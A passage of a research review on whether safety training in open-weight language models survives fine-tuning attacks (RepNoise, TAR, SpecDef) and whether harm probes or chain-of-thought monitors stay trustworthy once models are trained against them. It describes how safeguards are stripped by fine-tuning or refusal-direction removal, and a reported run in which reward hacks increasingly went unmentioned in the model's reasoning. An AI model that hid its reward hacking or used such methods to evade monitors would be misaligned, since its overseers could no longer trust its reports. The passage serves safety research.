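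The defence transferred less well to a more distant kind of harm. After an attacker trained it to write toxic text at the lowest learning rate, a model defended on BeaverTails had a toxicity score of 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if RepNoise had removed a general capacity for harm.

The defence also gave no clear benefit against jailbreaks. Optimised suffixes succeeded on 5% of 64 requests, down from 11% on the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. The other three attacks never succeeded on the original model, so the defence could not improve on those results. The defended model fully answered 71.4% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, down from 88.1%, mostly because it gave more partial refusals.

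On other models, some of the lowest harmfulness scores came from attacks that made the model's output incoherent. One attacked Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn with repetitive nonsense about corn. This stops the attacker, but the low score isn't evidence that the model continued to refuse.

### Did the information go away?

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the released RepNoise model. They shuffled the attacker's examples, which the original code presented in a fixed order, and ran each attack five times. At the middle and highest learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as an attacked model with no defence. When they switched to a widely used training program with the same settings, the attack succeeded consistently.

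An attacker needs only one success, so the worst run matters more than the average. The freezing test measured resistance to a fixed sequence of training examples. It is still evidence about what that resistance depended on, but the resistance was fragile.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence about whether RepNoise removes information. Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 100 examples, none of them harmful. One set gave the assistant a new, obedient persona, and the other contained ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning on either set largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Harmless examples can't teach a model how to commit crimes, so it must have kept much of the information it needed to answer.

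Rosati and colleagues had run similar tests and concluded that RepNoise mitigates such attacks, but their results were weaker than this suggests. On a five-point harmfulness scale, the persona examples raised the original model's score to 4.2 and the defended model's to 3.4. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the defended model was slightly more harmful than the original (2.13 against 1.68).

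In a newer study, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, some of the same researchers (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then trained it back in. They measured the knowledge with a four-choice test, where guessing gives a score of 0.25.

| Method | Accuracy before relearning | Steps to relearn, lower rate | Steps to relearn, higher rate |
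|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 0.325 | 40 | 30 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.251 | 33 | 23 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0.290 | 126 | 66 |

In every case, accuracy returned to between 0.61 and 0.64. A defence that fails after 40 training steps costs an attacker practically nothing.

If knowledge is so hard to remove once a model has learned it, developers could try not to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this by filtering the pretraining data. However, this changes the data and doesn't involve choosing which layers a safety loss applies to.

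### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training, which took the longest to undo in the table, puts the attack inside the training loop. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard pushes the hidden states on dangerous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. Each training step then simulates several steps of fine-tuning by an attacker and asks how safe the model would be afterwards:

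$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2\big].$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model is still safe. The second part uses harmless text $x$ and combines the next-token loss with a penalty for moving hidden states away from those of the starting model, $\theta_0$. Computing exactly how a change in $\theta$ alters the outcome of an attack would take a lot of computation, so TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

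The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for keeping the attacker's loss high, it learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions instead worked throughout the simulated attacks. In tests with up to 26 attack settings, TAR was far more resistant on average than 12 other safeguards, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning with small adapters.

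Qi, Wei and colleagues found that TAR's resistance may still depend on those first few steps. In failed attacks, the loss rose sharply at the start of fine-tuning, apparently because very large gradients damaged the model. Attacks that began more gently avoided this and largely recovered the knowledge. Even the original attacks, repeated with five random seeds, brought accuracy above 60% at least once for each of three settings. Training on harmless text unrelated to weapons also recovered much of the knowledge.

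The researchers recovered knowledge from an earlier TAR model without changing its weights. On the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, the model scored near the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, which showed that the standard test had missed knowledge the model still had.

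In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also tried removing the refusal direction.

| Attack success | Harmful fine-tuning | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| Training with the direction removed | 76.8% | 65.0% |
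| TAR and training with the direction removed | 43.0% | 67.0% |

RepNoise gave almost no protection against fine-tuning in these tests, though it is sensitive to its hyperparameters, and adjusting them further might have helped. TAR gave better protection but reduced the model's general knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

The table also suggests that resistance to fine-tuning and resistance to direction removal are largely separate. Training with the refusal direction removed helped only against removal of that direction, and combining it with TAR gave some protection against both attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks at another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that users who run a model themselves have easier options than fine-tuning,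 since they can manipulate its prompts or hidden states directly.

### Resistance without better recognition of harm

Safety should be harder to remove when later layers rely on a representation of harm, but it can also be hard to remove for other reasons, as with RepNoise.

Rosati and colleagues found a significant drop in harm-probe accuracy with an early version of RepNoise that used $\beta = 4$. The version behind the main results used $\beta = 0.001$, and its probes were only 0.003 less accurate than the original model's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

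| Version of RepNoise | Harm probe compared with the original model | Harmfulness after the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 4$ | Significantly less accurate | 0.65 |
| $\beta = 0.001$ | 0.003 less accurate | 0.12 |

The version that resisted fine-tuning well left harm about as readable as before, while the other made harm less readable but resisted poorly. Two versions are too few to establish a pattern, and the paper is inconsistent about whether $\beta$ weights the ascent term or the noise term. Still, neither version resisted fine-tuning because it represented harm more clearly. The better version's resistance also can't come from a large loss of harm information, at least not of the kind that a linear probe detects.

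Rosati, Zeng and colleagues show that a defence can slow fine-tuning without changing what the model computes at all. Their explanation starts from a standard result about gradient descent. Let $\theta_0$ be the released weights, $\theta_*$ the weights the attacker wants to reach, and $K$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves. With the best fixed learning rate, the gradient is sure to fall to a size $\epsilon$ within about

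$$\frac{K^2 \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. Doubling the curvature quadruples this number. Their method, SpecDef, therefore multiplies parts of selected weight matrices by a large factor and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect. The model gives the same outputs as before, but an attacker has to use tiny learning rates to keep training stable.

They also prove that this protection is limited. An attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by adding to the model, and the resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. The limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. More important for the question of depth, a SpecDef model can take many more training steps to corrupt while detecting harm no better than before. Surviving a long fine-tuning attack is therefore weak evidence that the model has a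 representation of harm, unless other tests support it.

The text a model is trained to produce can also make its safety last longer, even without a training loss on intermediate layers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) blame formulaic refusals for safety that doesn't last. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to a set of harmful requests began with the same five words. In their experiments, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, matching it near-perfectly within roughly 100 training steps. One would expect this if the model were learning a shortcut, in which its refusal hardly depends on what the request means.

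They replaced the fixed refusals with answers that explain why each request is harmful, and then fine-tuned the models further on ordinary data. After this further training, 58.7% to 70.1% of responses were harmful across three models, compared with 74.8% to 86.5% for models trained on fixed refusals. Tying the answer to the request evidently helps, but most of the safety behaviour still disappeared, even though the further training wasn't intended to remove it.

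## Can a probe still be trusted after the model has been trained on it?

Rosati and colleagues could use harm probes to check what RepNoise had done to a model because RepNoise doesn't train on a probe. A probe that supplies the loss is no longer an independent check. Training lowers the probe's error in whatever way is easiest, so a low error afterwards mainly shows that the optimisation worked. A probe can respond to vocabulary rather than harm even in a model that was never trained on that probe. Training on the probe may also shift the model's hidden states to suit that particular probe.

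### Changed behaviour or shifted hidden states

Suppose a probe reads the hidden states while a model writes, and outputs a probability $p$ that the answer is harmful. Developers then train the model to keep $p$ low. The average can fall because the model writes less harmful answers, because the same answers now produce different hidden states, or for both reasons. Let $\pi$ be the original model's distribution of answers and $h(y)$ its hidden state on an answer $y$, with $\pi'$ and $h'$ for the trained model. The average score is

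$$S(\pi, h) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\; p(h(y)),$$

and training changes it by

$$S(\pi', h') - S(\pi, h) = \underbrace{S(\pi', h) - S(\pi, h)}_{\text{different answers}} + \underbrace{S(\pi', h') - S(\pi', h)}_{\text{different hidden states}} .$$

Researchers can separate the effect of changed behaviour from that of shifted hidden states by running the original model on the trained model's answers. In an invented example, the probe's average score falls from 0.40 to 0.10 after training, but the original model's hidden states on the new answers score 0.30. Changed behaviour then accounts for 0.10 of the fall and shifted hidden states for 0.20. A developer who looked only at the final score would think behaviour had improved three times as much as it had.

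A harm loss on prompts is a simpler case because training can't change the prompts, so any improvement has to come from the hidden states. The model might have become better at recognising harm, but the loss could also fall without the hidden states carrying any new information. Suppose a probe without a constant term already classifies every prompt correctly, with $w \cdot h = 1$ for harmful prompts and $-1$ for harmless ones. Its loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.313$. If training doubles the component of every hidden state along $w$, the loss falls by about 60%, to $\ln(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.127$, but the probe classifies every prompt as before.

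The risk also depends on whether training penalises high probe scores or uses a loss on harm labels. The penalty rewards a model for making harm hard for the probe to detect. The label loss rewards the opposite, so concealment is less of a concern than the possibility that later layers don't use a strong signal at the supervised layer.

### Training a model to be less toxic

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested how well probes still work after being used as training targets. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not. They fitted each linear probe to 500 labelled responses, using the layer-20 hidden state averaged over each response's tokens.

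They then used the probes in two kinds of training:

- **Preference training.** The model wrote five responses to each comment. The probe selected the least and the most toxic, and DPO trained the model to favour the less toxic one. No gradient passed through the probe, so it affected the model only through its choice of responses.
- **Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty.** The model trained on 10,000 toxic comments with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p(h)$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss and $\lambda$ was 1. The probe stayed frozen, but the gradient passed through it into the model.

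In supervised fine-tuning, the training text is fixed, so the model can lower the penalty on that text only by shifting its hidden states. Preference training acts on the answers, and any shift in the hidden states is a side effect. The two methods therefore nearly separate the two parts of the formula.

After training the model, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes they had used in training, two held-out probes, and two new probes fitted to the trained model. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

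| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier selects | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe selects | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes select | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
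| Supervised, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. Preference training reduced that share whether probes or the text classifier selected the responses. Supervised fine-tuning made the model more toxic, as expected from the training text, and the penalty barely limited the increase.

#### Moved or removed?

In the supervised runs, the information seems to have moved slightly. When the penalty came from one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty, but new probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that training mostly lowered all the probe's scores without changing their order. Such a shift would not affect the AUC, which depends only on the order. A monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score would miss more toxic text until someone reset the threshold.

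The preference results are more surprising, because probes worked worse after training with the text classifier than after training with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. This is possible, but in every preference run the model received only pairs of texts, so the difference would have to come from which pairs the probe and the classifier selected, which Wehner and Fritz didn't examine.

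The AUC of 0.770 is also weak evidence that classifier training removed information. The older held-out probes still reached 0.866 on the same model, so a linear probe can do at least that well. The new probes may have scored lower because the trained model produced fewer toxic responses to train them on.

Using ten probes instead of one didn't lower toxicity further. In preference training, it raised the AUC of held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994, but Wehner and Fritz conclude that an ensemble is largely unnecessary when developers can fit new probes after training.

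These differences may not replicate, because each condition had one training run and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so 11% and 15% differ by four responses. The comparison also favours the text classifier, because the same classifier selected the training pairs and measured the final toxicity. Evaluating a model with a probe it was trained on creates the same problem.

Toxicity is also an easy case because the probe reads hidden states on the response's own words, and a model can hardly process an insult without representing it. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether their probe-trained models had stopped producing toxic content internally or had only kept it out of their answers. They cite earlier work reporting that, in other settings, activations can change so that a monitor misses the behaviour it was meant to detect.

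### What happened when training reached the written reasoning

The clearest recent case of a training signal damaging a monitor involves chains of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run in which the training signal also acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

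Meanwhile, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted mentions would have thought the model had improved a lot, even though it was getting worse.

Hacking-related terms remained about equally frequent throughout a comparable run where the training signal could not reach the reasoning. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although the affected run was small and not part of any production model.

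Such pressure doesn't always have a measurable effect. OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning, then published evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The amount of pressure may matter. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward could improve both ability and alignment when optimisation was light. But developers don't always know how much pressure they are applying. Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos and didn't notice the error for a long time, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

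#### Only an analogy for hidden states

A model can often act on a thought without writing it down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that monitoring written reasoning misses harms that need no complex reasoning. Every answer, however, depends on the model's hidden states. A model can't use the fact that a request is harmful without representing that fact somewhere, although it may do so at a layer or in a form that a particular probe doesn't read.

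Researchers can also recover information more easily from hidden states than from the model's text. If the information moves during training, they can fit a new probe to the trained model, as Wehner and Fritz did, but they can't recover a sentence that the model never wrote.

Hidden states may be more vulnerable than written reasoning in one respect. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning tries different texts and rewards the better ones. When a loss is backpropagated through a probe, the gradient gives exactly how each weight should change to alter the probe's score. Google's result is therefore a reason to check for the same failure in probes, but we can't use it to predict how large the failure would be.

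### Should developers train on model internals at all?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on how it produced that output or on a technique for analysing how it did so. He says developers need such techniques to detect misbehaviour, and training on one teaches the model to defeat it.

This is a serious objection to per-layer safety losses. Harm probes are one of the few ways to check whether safety training has changed more than the model's output, and these losses make a harm probe's output a training target.

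Training only on outputs doesn't fully protect the monitoring tools either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two ways this training can make written reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Since safe-looking reasoning makes a safe answer more likely, rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. In the toxicity study, the drop in probe performance after classifier-based training, if real, may be a similar effect.

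#### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should investigate such training. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of behaviour but forbid measures of internals. Some goals may even be easier to specify internally, such as having a model behave well for the right reasons rather than only because it knows someone is watching.

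Nanda argues that training tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe has to be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn.

This argument is fairly favourable to a harm-label loss. Ordinary safety training does not reward a model for misclassifying harm internally, so carrying a correct signal has little downside. But the easiest way to reduce the loss may still be to detect a trigger word, and the argument does not rule that out.

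Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep refitting during training than about frozen ones. If the probe is frozen, developers can probably fit a new one afterwards, but a penalty from a constantly updated probe may teach the model to avoid any representation that a probe can read. This concern largely reverses with a harm-label loss, because training the probe alongside the model rewards the model for keeping harm readable.

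Nanda accepts that the strongest concern is losing the ability to test a model by examining its internals, but doubts that current tools are reliable enough for such tests and doesn't yet trust any lie detector. These doubts are a good reason to improve the tools but a weaker reason to train on them, since an unreliable probe is also a poor training target.

#### Byrnes's narrower exception

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, largely agrees with Mowshowitz about language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) calls the straightforward version of this training almost definitely a very bad idea for them, unless the tools become good enough to detect every problematic thought.

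The exception is a system that stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. People seem to work somewhat like this. Someone can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, which suggests that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs. In Byrnes's proposal, a tool reads the system's beliefs and influences the reward, but the reward changes only the desires. Prediction errors update the beliefs, so no gradient directly pushes them into a form the tool would misread.

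Byrnes later corrected this, noting that if such a system happened on a deceptive plan that didn't trigger the alarm, the reward would still make it repeat that plan. The separation prevents training from directly creating such plans, but training can still select them.

Ordinary language models don't have this separation. Preference training with a probe resembles Byrnes's proposal in that no gradient passes through the probe, but it still updates the weights that produce the hidden states the probe reads. In the comments on the post, one reader suggested updating only the parameters responsible for desires, but noted that such parameters may not exist.

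*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours using such measures more, but acknowledges that they also partly reward hidden misbehaviour. The toxicity study supports this view somewhat, but its 1-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to a much more capable one that has learned to conceal its aims.

### Checks to keep separate from training

Developers can still learn something from probes after training on one, provided they set other tests aside beforehand. They also have to avoid using those tests to make decisions outside the loss. For example, choosing the training run with the best score on a held-out probe is a mild form of training on that probe.

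Held-out probes need to differ from the training probe in more than their random sample of examples. Wehner and Fritz drew the examples for both from one collection of comments, labelled by one classifier, so both could learn the classifier's mistakes. For a harm loss, researchers should fit the held-out probes to reworded harmful requests and to harmless requests on the same topics, at layers and tokens where the loss was not applied. Using different kinds of probe also helps. Wehner and Fritz point to work by Gupta and Jenner in which probes that used attention or took the maximum over tokens were more robust than standard linear probes.

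Researchers can retrain a probe to test whether the information is still available in another form. They should fit one new probe to the original model and another to the trained model, using the same examples for both, so that a difference in the data isn't mistaken for a difference between the models. Comparing the old and new probes then helps to interpret the result.

| Held-out probe from before training | New probe fitted after training | Most likely explanation |
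|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The information is still where it was |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The information has moved |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The information is gone, or this kind of probe can't read it |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The new probe had too few or unsuitable examples |

None of these results shows that the model uses the information, so researchers still need causal tests, such as copying hidden states between matched requests, as Reblitz-Richardson did. If the model has been trained on a probe, the direction to copy should come from a held-out probe.

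Behavioural tests are also necessary. They should measure the refusal gap on wordings and attacks not used in training, including attacks adapted to the finished model. The judge that scores the answers should be different from the one that supplied the training labels, and people should read a sample of the answers to catch errors the two judges share.
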